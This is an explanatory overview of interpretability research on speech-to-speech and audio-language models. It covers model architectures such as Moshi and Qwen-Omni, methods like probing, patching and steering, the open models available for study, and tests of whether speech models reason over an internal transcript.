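# Research priorities for speech interpretability when open models and tools are scarce

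## What is a speech-to-speech model, and how do researchers look inside one?

A speech-to-speech model is a neural network that takes spoken audio as input and produces spoken audio as output. The older design for voice assistants is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a text model generates an answer, and a synthesiser converts the answer to speech. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, still count the cascade as a strong baseline for many tasks. But a transcript omits paralinguistic information, which is whatever a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, emphasis and who is speaking. Recognition errors also carry over into the answer, and every component adds delay. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, put the typical delay of such pipelines at several seconds, while people in conversation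 take about 230 milliseconds to reply.

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers developed most of its methods on text models, and work on speech has lagged. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) calls the area underexplored. Outside researchers can inspect the internals of only some speech models, and most of the software is designed for text. A small group with little computing time therefore has to choose what to study first, and choosing well requires understanding how these models work.

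### From microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose someone takes two seconds to ask aloud for the capital of Peru. The microphone delivers a waveform, which is a list of air-pressure readings. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical way to process it. At 16,000 readings a second, the question is 32,000 numbers. The software converts them into a spectrogram with about 200 columns, one for every 10 milliseconds, each recording the energy in 128 frequency bands. An audio encoder, a network already trained on large amounts of speech, condenses the columns into a shorter sequence of vectors. In Qwen2.5-Omni each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, so the question becomes about 50 vectors.

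Developers keep shortening this sequence. Each vector covers 80 milliseconds in Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and 160 in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), so the Peru question shrinks to 25 vectors and then to 12 or 13. Shorter sequences save computation, but they also leave researchers fewer vectors for studying timing. A researcher looking for the stress on a 200-millisecond syllable has about five vectors to examine in Qwen2.5-Omni and barely more than one in Qwen3.5-Omni.

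An adapter, which some papers call a projector or connector, converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can read. It can be very small. The adapter in MiniMind-O, a small open model, has two layers, and its outputs replace placeholder tokens in the text input, according to the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026). Developers often freeze the encoder and the language model and use the adapter to connect them, as *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) points out. The language model inside the speech model is then the same network that researchers may already have studied with text. Qwen2.5-Omni's developers, however, froze the language model only for the first stage of training and then updated the whole model.

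The adapter's output goes to the text backbone, which is a language model. It is a transformer, a stack of layers that processes a sequence of positions, one for each audio vector or text token. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, an output matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token of its answer, in this case "Lima".

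A speech-generating component then produces codec tokens, discrete codes that represent short slices of audio. A codec decoder turns the codes back into a waveform for the loudspeaker. Arora and colleagues write the general scheme as a series of functions, which compresses to

$$Y = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Seq}(\mathrm{Adp}(\mathrm{Enc}(X)))),$$

where $X$ is the incoming waveform, $Y$ the outgoing one, and $\mathrm{Seq}$ covers both the backbone and the speech generator. In practice $\mathrm{Seq}$ runs again and again, each time with its own earlier output added to the input.

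### Moshi

Moshi, from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, is a full-duplex model, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It receives and produces audio continuously rather than in turns, and when it isn't speaking, its output decodes to near-silence.

The system runs at 12.5 frames a second, or 80 milliseconds a frame. A codec called Mimi encodes each frame as eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks with 2,048 entries. This produces 100 tokens for each second of audio, compared with three or four text tokens for a second of spoken English. Défossez and colleagues trained the first codebook to imitate WavLM, a speech model whose vectors track linguistic content, and left the other seven to capture the acoustic detail needed to reproduce the sound faithfully.

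A single transformer would be slow at producing tokens at that rate, so Moshi divides the work. A large Temporal Transformer advances one frame at a time and summarises everything so far in a vector $z_s$. A small Depth Transformer of six layers then fills in the tokens of that frame one after another:

$$z_s = \mathrm{Tr}_{\mathrm{Temp}}(V_0,\dots,V_{s-1}), \qquad l_{s,k} = \mathrm{Tr}_{\mathrm{Depth}}(z_s, V_{s,1},\dots,V_{s,k-1}).$$

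Here $V_{s,k}$ is the token in stream $k$ at frame $s$, and $l_{s,k}$ holds the scores for the candidate tokens. There are 17 streams: eight for the user's audio, eight for Moshi's own audio and one for text. The Temporal Transformer is the text backbone. It has 32 layers and began as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that the same team built for this purpose. In the first round of audio training, half of the batches were still pure text, to preserve Helium's knowledge. That share fell to a tenth and then to zero in later rounds, so the finished backbone is derived from Helium but not identical to it.

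Kyutai calls the text stream the inner monologue. At each frame, Moshi produces a text token before the audio tokens, which greatly improves the linguistic quality of its speech. About 65 percent of the text tokens are padding, because a spoken word usually spans more frames than it has text tokens. Researchers can also make Moshi start talking immediately by forcing a special token into the text stream.

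The inner monologue covers only Moshi's own words. The team left out a transcript of the user because transcribing in real time would be hard and using an outside speech recogniser would defeat the purpose of the design. An investigator can therefore read what Moshi is about to say, but has no transcript of the user's question and must recover it from activations.

Moshi uses lookup tables, rather than a separate adapter like MiniMind-O's, to turn each of the 17 tokens into a vector, and then adds the vectors together. The user's voice, Moshi's voice and Moshi's text therefore enter the residual stream as one sum at one position. This also means that intervening on the audio alone takes more care in Moshi than in a model that gives audio and text separate positions, where a researcher can just intervene at the audio positions.

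### The Thinker and the Talker

Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models use separate components to generate text and speech. The Thinker takes in audio, images and text and writes a text answer, much as any language model would. The Talker, a smaller transformer, turns that answer into codec tokens.

The Thinker passes different information to the Talker in different versions, which affects where an investigator should look. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives both the Thinker's internal vectors and its output text tokens. Qwen Team gives a reason for each. The vectors give the Talker some advance indication of content and tone, which it needs because speech has to begin before the sentence is complete. But the vectors group words by meaning and not by sound, so the Talker also needs the tokens to determine which word to pronounce.

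In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's internal representations of the text. It gets the written tokens plus features derived from the audio and video input. The Qwen Team reasons that tokens and their embeddings hold equivalent information. The separation also lets a safety filter or a search tool edit the text before the Talker voices it. The change matters a great deal for interpretability because in Qwen2.5-Omni, information the Thinker computed while composing its answer could affect the voice without appearing in the text. Qwen3-Omni removes that route, so information about tone has to reach the Talker through the audio features, the conversation history or the Talker's own instructions.

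Qwen3.5-Omni keeps the division but interleaves text and speech tokens in a single stream, because their different rates had caused skipped words and garbled numbers. Qwen Team offers the model through a developer API.

Close to nine-tenths of Qwen3-Omni's parameters are in its text backbone, the Thinker, according to the published component sizes. The Thinker has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. The Talker has 3 billion, the audio encoder 650 million and the final waveform generator 200 million. This is a fair reason to start with the text backbone, though parameter counts are a poor guide to where a particular behaviour comes from.

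### Models that listen but answer in text

Most evidence about the internals of speech models comes from audio-language models, a simpler kind of system that takes audio as input and answers in text. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, such a model learns $p(\text{text} \mid \text{speech}, \text{text})$, the probability of a written answer given speech and a written instruction. Moshi instead learns the joint distribution $p(\text{text}, \text{speech} \mid \text{text}, \text{speech})$.

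Findings about audio-language models apply best to a Thinker, because a Thinker without its Talker is an audio-language model. Qwen2.5-Omni took its audio encoder from Qwen2-Audio, which answers only in text and appears in several interpretability studies. The case for applying them to Moshi is weaker, because its backbone receives codec tokens in summed streams and has to produce speech while more speech comes in. Since audio-language models don't produce speech, researchers can't use them to study how a model controls its tone of voice or when it stops speaking.

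### Present in the model, or used by it

A recording of an angry speaker changes a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for that input. Even if researchers can detect the anger in those numbers, it may not affect the answer, because later layers may not use it. Researchers therefore distinguish between information that is *present*, meaning an observer can recover it from the activations, and information the model *uses*, meaning that changing that part of the activations changes the output. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, call methods that test for presence observational and methods that test for use interventional, and they note that speech research still relies heavily on observational methods.

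**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, wrote emotional recordings into Moshi's own output stream and trained a probe at each layer to tell four emotions and a neutral voice apart. The best, at layer 10, was right 60.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20. Kuli tested each probe on speakers missing from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising voices.

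A probe can show only that information is present in a model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a powerful enough probe can score well on noise. They recommend using simple probes and judging each by how much its accuracy exceeds that of the same kind of probe trained on random labels. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because the information may take a form that the probe cannot detect.

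**The logit lens.** This method skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate activation:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The result is a ranking of words by how strongly the activation promotes them at that depth. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* uses a similar method, which finds the text token nearest to each adapter output and checks whether it transcribes, translates or transliterates the speech.

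The logit lens also shows that information is present in a layer, not that the model uses it. It assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output layer expects, but they often do not, so a meaningless ranking is weak evidence that the information is absent. The lens is further limited for speech because it can only return vocabulary items. This suits questions about recognised words, but a rising pitch or a particular speaker's timbre may have no corresponding token.

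In **activation patching**, the researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives a small example with an audio classifier that correctly labels one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. Inserting the output of the first feed-forward module from the vacuum-cleaner run into the rain run raises the "vacuum cleaner" score from 0.002 to 7.753 and changes the label from rain to vacuum cleaner.

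Chen and colleagues scaled the idea up to five audio-language models. They asked each model about a recording (a clean run), replaced the recording with silence (a corrupted run), and then repeated the silent run with some clean activations put back. The recovery rate measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

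A value near 1 means the patched activations were enough to restore the answer, and a value near 0 means they contributed nothing. Recovery was highest at the last token before the answer in every model tested.

Patching gives evidence that a model uses information in the patched state, but which information it tests depends on the pair of recordings. A recording of speech differs from silence in words, emotion, speaker and background noise all at once, so the patched state may carry any of them. To isolate tone, a researcher needs a matched-content pair, meaning two recordings of the same words spoken in different ways. Patching many components also takes a lot of compute, because each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it is less accurate.

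**Steering.** The usual recipe is difference of means. Researchers average the activations for one kind of input, subtract the average for another, and add the resulting direction while the model runs:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{angry}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{neutral}], \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has a causal influence. This does not by itself show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary operation. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

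Kuli's study shows that a probe can detect an emotion in a model even when steering towards that emotion works poorly. A probe at layer 24 of Moshi distinguished angry from happy speech 75 percent of the time. But when Kuli steered Moshi towards anger with the words held fixed, an emotion classifier gave the audio an average anger score of 0.177, against 0.717 for real angry recordings, and scored it higher for happiness than for anger. Steering towards sadness worked well. Random directions of the same size barely changed the emotion scores, so the angry vector did have an effect, though not the intended one.

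**Erasure.** Also known as ablation, erasure removes information and tests whether performance suffers. Given a direction $w$ from a probe, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

A clear drop in performance after erasure is evidence that the model used the erased information. If performance doesn't drop, the result is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A drop can also mislead if the erased direction carried something else. This is a concern in speech because pitch helps to signal not only emotion but also who is speaking and whether a sentence is a question.

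**Sparse autoencoders.** Probes, steering and erasure all require researchers to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for properties without labels. It re-expresses an activation $h$ as a combination of a few active features $z$ from a large learned dictionary, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction from $z$. The left-hand term rewards accuracy and the other rewards using few features. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, which researchers then identify from the inputs that activate it most. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, did this for audio-language models by collecting the audio clips that best represented each feature and naming it with automatic captions. They checked the names with human listeners and with steering.

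On its own, an SAE shows only that a concept is present in the model. Steering or erasing the corresponding feature gives evidence that the model uses it. SAEs are also the hardest of these methods to set up. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of the features may never activate, according to Barez and colleagues, and Cirillo and colleagues add that the dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher cares about. For a team that already knows it wants to study a particular concept, such as sarcasm, a probe followed by patching is more direct.

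### Three ways to spend limited effort

A small team could go in three directions. It could study the text backbone and treat audio as another input that arrives through an adapter. This is the best way to test whether what researchers know about text models still holds when the question is spoken, and it lets the team reuse methods that, according to *Represented but Ignored* (2026), came out of work on text-only models. It could instead study the emotion, speaker identity and timing that only speech carries. This could show whether a model acts on the way someone says something and how it shapes its own voice in reply, which can't be learned from text models. Or the team could first build tools and data, such as software that handles audio positions and codec streams properly, or collections of matched-content pairs. That is the best way to learn whether a finding on one model holds on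 the next, and how easily another group can check it. Most real projects mix the three, but time spent on one is taken from the others, so the order matters.

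## Which models can outsiders study, and which have they studied?

Probing, patching and steering all require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights they can download. Until recently that left very few speech-to-speech models. *FLM-Audio* (September 2025), which introduced an open full-duplex model, compared earlier full-duplex systems and marked only Moshi and Freeze-Omni as released. By December 2026 there were at least ten open speech-to-speech models, and the table lists the main ones. A dash marks a point to check with the developer before building a study on the model.

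| Model | Released | Parameters | Text backbone | Untouched backbone public? | Training data public? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (Kyutai) | 2024 | 7B | Helium | – | – | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (Alibaba) | 2025 | 30B Thinker, 3B Talker | Qwen3 | Yes | No | Apache 2.0 |
| PersonaPlex (NVIDIA) | January 2026 | 7B | Helium, through Moshi | – | – | NVIDIA Open Model License, CC-BY-4.0 |
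| BayLing-Duplex (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | June 2026 | – | Inherited from GLM-4-Voice | – | – | – |
| Gander | September 2026 | – | Inherited from MiniCPM-o 4.5 | – | Yes | – |
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat (NVIDIA) | September 2026 | 11B | Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Base | Yes | – | – |
| AmphionLive | December 2026 | 1.7B, 4B and 9B | Public text models | Yes | Yes | – |

The term "open" covers a range of release arrangements. Alibaba put Qwen3-Omni under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the journalist Halfacree points out in *Alibaba Cloud Releases the "Open" Qwen3-Omni, Its First "Natively End-to-End Omni-Modal AI"* that Alibaba did not provide everything needed to rebuild it. PersonaPlex is a fine-tuned Moshi that takes its role and voice from prompts. NVIDIA sets out the model's terms in *personaplex-7b-v1* (2026) and asks for contact details before giving access. The information about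 Moshi's own licence comes from a secondary source, ComfyUI Wiki's *NVIDIA Releases PersonaPlex-7B-v1* (2026).

### What each model is good for

The column on untouched backbones matters most to a team that wants to study the text model inside the speech model. A researcher who has the original text model can give it a written question, give the speech model the same question as audio, and compare activations layer by layer. Giving the speech model the written question too separates the effect of speech training from the effect of audio input.

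AmphionLive looks very well suited to this. Wu (2026), in *AmphionLive*, adapted public text models using LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves an original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one, so their product can change $W$ in only a few independent directions. A researcher could in principle shrink or remove this correction one layer at a time and see which behaviours disappear. Researchers could also use the three model sizes to check whether a mechanism in the smallest model appears in the largest. The release is too new to have a record of interpretability work.

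Freeze-Omni, the other early release, makes the comparison even simpler. Its developers built the speech interface around a frozen language model, according to the overview *Voice Agents* (2026), so the backbone has the same weights as the text model.

NVIDIA's VoiceChat provides a running transcript of the user's words, which Moshi lacks. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a side branch that produces this transcript without passing it to the backbone, so the backbone still has to work from the audio. The model shares one of Moshi's difficulties, because it adds the user's audio, its own text and any function-call tokens into a single vector at each 80-millisecond step. It is also a poor choice for studying expressive speech. NVIDIA trained the speech generator separately, and the generator receives only text and control tokens from the backbone, plus a three-second sample of the target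 voice. Anything the backbone computes about tone can therefore affect the speech only through the backbone's choice and timing of words.

Other candidates are unsuitable for studying timing. *BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026) presents a full-duplex model that runs on a single language model. But *D2* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports that BayLing-Duplex processes speech in 800-millisecond chunks and takes several seconds to respond. BayLing-Duplex was also built from GLM-4-Voice, which could already speak, so a researcher who wants the text-only ancestor has to go back to the model GLM-4-Voice was built from.

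### A model that never saw text

The models in the table all descend from text models. Block, the American payments company, used a different approach for Dessa, a full-duplex model released as a research preview. Block's *Dessa* reports that the company trained the model from scratch on human conversation, with no text and no pretrained network.

It is unclear whether outsiders can study Dessa's internals. Block offers a download and says that Dessa runs on a recent high-end MacBook, but software that runs locally does not always expose its weights in a usable form, and the announcement gives no licence for them. Block is also offering early access to a small group of AI safety researchers to find unanticipated risks. This may or may not include access to activations.

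Dessa has no text backbone to study, and the logit lens would be of little help because a model trained without text presumably has only units of sound in its output vocabulary, not words. Dessa would still be useful for comparison. If researchers found that Moshi and Dessa represent sarcasm in the same way, text pretraining could not be what produces that representation in both. Researchers could run a modest version of this test on the older dGSLM without waiting for Block. dGSLM also learned from two-channel recordings without text, and *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) lists it among the open systems that researchers can host themselves.

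### The systems people talk to

The most widely used voice systems are closed. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to IT之家's *GPT-Live-1/mini登场* (2026). Since July 2026 ChatGPT Voice has run on GPT-Live, a family of full-duplex models announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Paying users get GPT-Live-1 by default and free users a smaller version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on 19 November, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

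Developers can use GPT-Live-1 for five cents a minute. They receive its speech, the text of its reply and a transcript of the user's speech, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists fine-tuning as unsupported. This access allows behavioural experiments, such as playing the model the same sentence in two tones of voice and comparing its answers, but not probing or patching.

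GPT-Live-1 can also pass harder questions to a separate text model, such as GPT-6 Astra, while it keeps the conversation going. Some of the reasoning behind a spoken answer may therefore take place outside the speech model. The original Moshi does not work this way, so we could learn little about how ChatGPT Voice answers a hard question from a study that correctly located reasoning in particular layers of Moshi. AmphionLive is closer to GPT-Live in this respect, since it pairs a fast spoken front end with a slower text agent. Gander is also closer. Zhao (2026) built it from MiniCPM-o 4.5 in *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* and released it with its code and data. OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's internal design, so we can compare these systems with it only in outline.

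Other large developers also keep their newest voice models closed. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) presented the full-duplex model Seeduplex in April 2026. Alibaba's closed releases are more worrying for researchers, because so much existing work relies on its open models. It launched Qwen3.5-Omni without publishing weights or naming a licence, The Decoder reported at the time. On 30 November it followed with Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, a full-duplex model available through an API, according to 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026). Qwen3-Omni, from 2025, therefore appears to be the latest Qwen-Omni model with open weights.

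### Which models have researchers examined?

The table below lists the models examined in five interpretability studies from 2025 and 2026. Four of the studies appeared in the previous section. The fifth, *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026), tested when full-duplex models start talking.

| Study | Models examined | Do the models speak? | What the researchers measured or changed |
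|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* | Audio-language models | No | Adapter outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Five audio-language models | No | Activations, by patching |
| Faisal and colleagues | Audio-language models | No | Sparse autoencoder features |
| Kuli | Moshi | Yes | Activations, by probing and steering |
| Peng and colleagues | Moshi and PersonaPlex | Yes | Probabilities of text tokens |

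Three of the five studies used audio-language models, and two used models that speak. Only Kuli worked on the internal layers of a speaking model, so the imbalance is larger than those counts suggest. Peng and colleagues compared the behaviour of five model families, but their internal evidence comes from the output end of two of them, where they read the probability that the model was about to produce a word. Five studies are a small sample of the field, but the preference for audio-language models is easy to understand. These models usually give audio its own positions in the sequence, and their written answers are easy to score. With a model that speaks, someone also has to judge how the answer sounds and when it starts.

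### What a narrow choice of models does to the evidence

Peng and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of relying on one model. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics, synthesised them, and counted how often each model began speaking within four seconds of a chosen sentence. In one condition, 1.5 seconds of silence followed a neutral sentence. MiniCPM-o 4.5 started speaking in 98 percent of those trials, PersonaPlex in 83, VoiceChat in 20 and Moshi in 12. Without the silence, Moshi spoke in 7 percent of trials and PersonaPlex in 10. Testing Moshi alone would have suggested that a pause hardly matters, yet it had a large effect on PersonaPlex, which is a fine-tuned Moshi.

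Some of the spread between model families may come from differences in how the team detected speech. The team used text tokens for Moshi and PersonaPlex, turn markers for VoiceChat, and a once-a-second listen-or-speak signal for MiniCPM-o 4.5. These differences can't explain the gap between Moshi and PersonaPlex, because the team measured both in the same way.

Some of these models are closely related, so counting them by name overstates how many independent checks of a result are available. Replicating a Moshi result in PersonaPlex is weaker evidence than replicating it in AmphionLive, because PersonaPlex and Moshi share a backbone, a codec and much of their training. MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Gander are similarly related.

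Most full-duplex benchmarks also concentrate on English, as Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026) note in *M3-DuplexBench*. When they tested models in Japanese as well, the Japanese models were worse at telling the end of a turn from a pause within it. Japanese models may not use the same turn-taking mechanism as English ones.

Memory requirements also limit which models a group with a small budget can study. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory just for its weights. Qwen3-Omni's Thinker needs about 60 gigabytes because the software normally loads all its parameters, not just the active ones. A group with one modest graphics card may therefore use a compressed copy, such as gorack's *PersonaPlex-7B Q4_K (WebGPU)*, an unofficial version that stores weights at roughly 4 bits each so that the model can run in a browser.

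Compression rounds the weights, which slightly changes the activations that researchers measure. Even if the compressed model converses as well as the original, a faint probe signal or the best strength for a steering vector may differ, so the results strictly apply only to the compressed model. Careful researchers would explore with the compressed model and then repeat their main result on the full weights, perhaps on a rented machine. Compression is less necessary for the smallest AmphionLive model, whose uncompressed weights take up about 3.4 gigabytes.

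### How scarce are open models now?

The shortage of downloadable models has largely ended, and dialogue data has become more plentiful. *Easy Turn* (September 2025) still described open full-duplex training data as scarce, and added 1,145 hours of speech for training turn-taking detectors. *DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, July 2026) presented an open corpus of 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese conversation, with each speaker on a separate channel. Wu's release added 55,800 hours of generated dialogue.

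Both corpora have limits for interpretability research. Nakata and colleagues used software to separate and restore voices from podcasts, which may alter the fine acoustic detail that a study of emotion depends on. Wu's dialogues are synthetic. Both are training corpora, and neither supplies what a patching experiment on tone needs, which is pairs of utterances that match in content but differ in tone.

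Few models come with a public backbone, public data and clear terms of use, and the systems that most people talk to remain closed. Studies of the available models may be even scarcer. Researchers could download Moshi for two years before Kuli's work on its emotional speech appeared, and most of the 2026 models have not yet been studied in that way.

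## Does a speech model reason over an internal transcript?

Starting with the text backbone makes the most sense if a speech model converts sound into something like words and then handles them as a text model would. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) derived a prediction from this premise and tested it on four audio-language models. When a transcript contains everything a task requires, a speech model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, as a cascade built on the same language model.

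### How much does a transcript leave out?

Billa calls the information that a transcript loses the acoustic surplus. For audio $A$, its transcript $T$ and the correct label $Y$,

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y).$$

$I(A;Y)$ is the mutual information between audio and label, which is the number of bits by which hearing the audio reduces uncertainty about the label. $I(T;Y)$ is the same quantity for the transcript alone.

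Suppose the task is to sort news headlines into four equally common topics. Before hearing a headline, a listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about its topic. In Billa's experiment, software generated the speech from the text of the headlines, so the voice gave no extra clue to the topic. The surplus is therefore only the information lost through transcription errors, and that loss appears to be very small. Cascades using the large and small versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, both sorted 85.0 percent of the headlines correctly.

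Sarcasm is different, because "I really love this place!" has the same transcript whether or not the speaker means it. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated the surplus on 690 television clips, half of them sarcastic, so the initial uncertainty was 1 bit. Their best audio classifier removed about 0.22 bits of it and their best text classifier about 0.02, leaving a surplus of 0.20 bits. For emotion in podcasts, they estimated a surplus of 0.46 bits. These figures depend on the classifiers. The text classifier was a fine-tuned GPT-2 that saw one sentence at a time, and a stronger model with access to the preceding dialogue might detect more sarcasm from the words, which would shrink the surplus.

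A surplus of zero means that the best possible use of the transcript would be as accurate as the best possible use of the audio. It doesn't guarantee that two systems will agree, because both can have the words and still interpret them differently, as different text models often do. Billa's prediction of identical answers needs the further assumption that both systems process the words with the same language model in much the same way.

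### Comparing a model with its own cascade

If a speech model built on Llama disagrees with a cascade built on Qwen, the cause could be the audio or the difference between Llama and Qwen. Billa therefore used matched-backbone cascades, which pair Whisper with the language model inside each speech model. For Ultravox, an open model from Fixie.ai, that language model was Llama-3.1-8B.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

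$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two systems agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four equally common topics, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.93 means the systems agree on about 95 percent of items.

Ultravox's agreement with its matched cascade was 0.93 on AG News, the headline task. It was 0.78 on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, and 0.75 on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On CommonsenseQA, agreement with a cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.65, so the mismatched backbone had inflated the apparent effect of direct audio processing by 0.13. The correction was larger on sarcasm, where agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.55 with the matched cascade.

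When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a headline, they also chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong topics would give 33 percent, but this is a weak baseline because many headlines have one tempting wrong answer. Both systems filed a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song under business instead of technology, for example. A more informative comparison is that speech models consistently shared more errors with matched cascades than with mismatched ones. In 81 percent of the shared headline errors, the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model's classification.

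Ultravox is close to a best case for the hypothesis because its developers trained it to respond to speech as it would to text. According to Fixie.ai's *Model Card for Ultravox*, they froze the language model and trained the audio components so that the model's output scores for speech would match its scores for text. High agreement with a Llama cascade shows that this training worked, but it is much weaker evidence about models whose developers had other aims or retrained the language model.

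Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, at 0.54 to 0.85 on the three tasks, and Billa concludes that it processes speech differently. But the cascade may not have used the matching language model. Billa used Qwen2-7B, while *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names the older Qwen-7B as the foundation and *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) names Qwen2.5-7B. Chu and colleagues are presumably right, since they built the model. A mismatch could also explain why kappa on SST-2 fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when Billa switched from Qwen2.5-7B to the supposedly matched Qwen2-7B. Even the correct starting model would be an imperfect match, since Chu and colleagues trained the language model as well as the audio encoder.

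Typing the transcript into the speech model itself would avoid the problem. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) instead fine-tunes the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni and a cascade of the same size on the same text data. It also includes a condition with error-free transcripts to separate recognition errors from other factors.

Noise also weakens the equivalence between speech models and cascades. When Billa added background babble as loud as the speech, the strongest Whisper cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on the three tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on CommonsenseQA and SST-2. If these models form an internal transcript, it is probably less reliable than Whisper's when the audio is noisy.

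### Reading text out of the layers

Many internal processes could produce matching answers, so Billa also examined the activations of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Billa trained a probe at each of nine layers in both models to spell out the spoken words character by character, with a score of 1 meaning perfect spelling. In Ultravox the score rose from 0.03 at the first layer to 0.20 at the last. In Qwen2-Audio it stayed near 0.50 through layer 20 and then fell to 0.29. The low scores partly reflect the weakness of the probe, since the same kind of probe scored only 0.26 at the last layer of Whisper, a model built to transcribe speech.

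The model with more readable text agreed less with its cascade, so the probe results don't fully match behaviour. Billa's explanation is that Qwen2-Audio's encoder gives the language model text-like vectors from the start, whereas Ultravox's language model has to build them up layer by layer. Pitch and loudness were still partly readable at the last layer of both models, so text had not completely replaced the acoustic information.

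The logit lens reversed the ranking of the two models. Billa decoded the activations into tokens and counted how many appeared anywhere in the true transcript. For Ultravox, the share was close to zero until layer 16 and reached 34 percent at the last layer, while for Qwen2-Audio it peaked at 23 percent. The decoded text was often a loose paraphrase. For a recording that mentioned the House of Commons on 27 April 1992, the lens returned "the House of Commons in July". A language model's last layer normally predicts the next token, so some of the decoded text is probably a prediction of what comes next, which may explain the wrong date.

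Billa then tested whether the text decoded from Ultravox's last layer was good enough to answer from by giving it, with the same instructions, to a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B that never received the audio. The table compares that second Llama with the ordinary Whisper cascade. MELD tests emotion recognition using dialogue from the television series *Friends*.

| Task | Second Llama's agreement with Ultravox (kappa) | Whisper cascade's agreement with Ultravox (kappa) | Second Llama's accuracy | Ultravox's accuracy |
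|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.14 | 0.74 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.25 | 0.80 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| MELD (emotion) | 0.15 | 0.56 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

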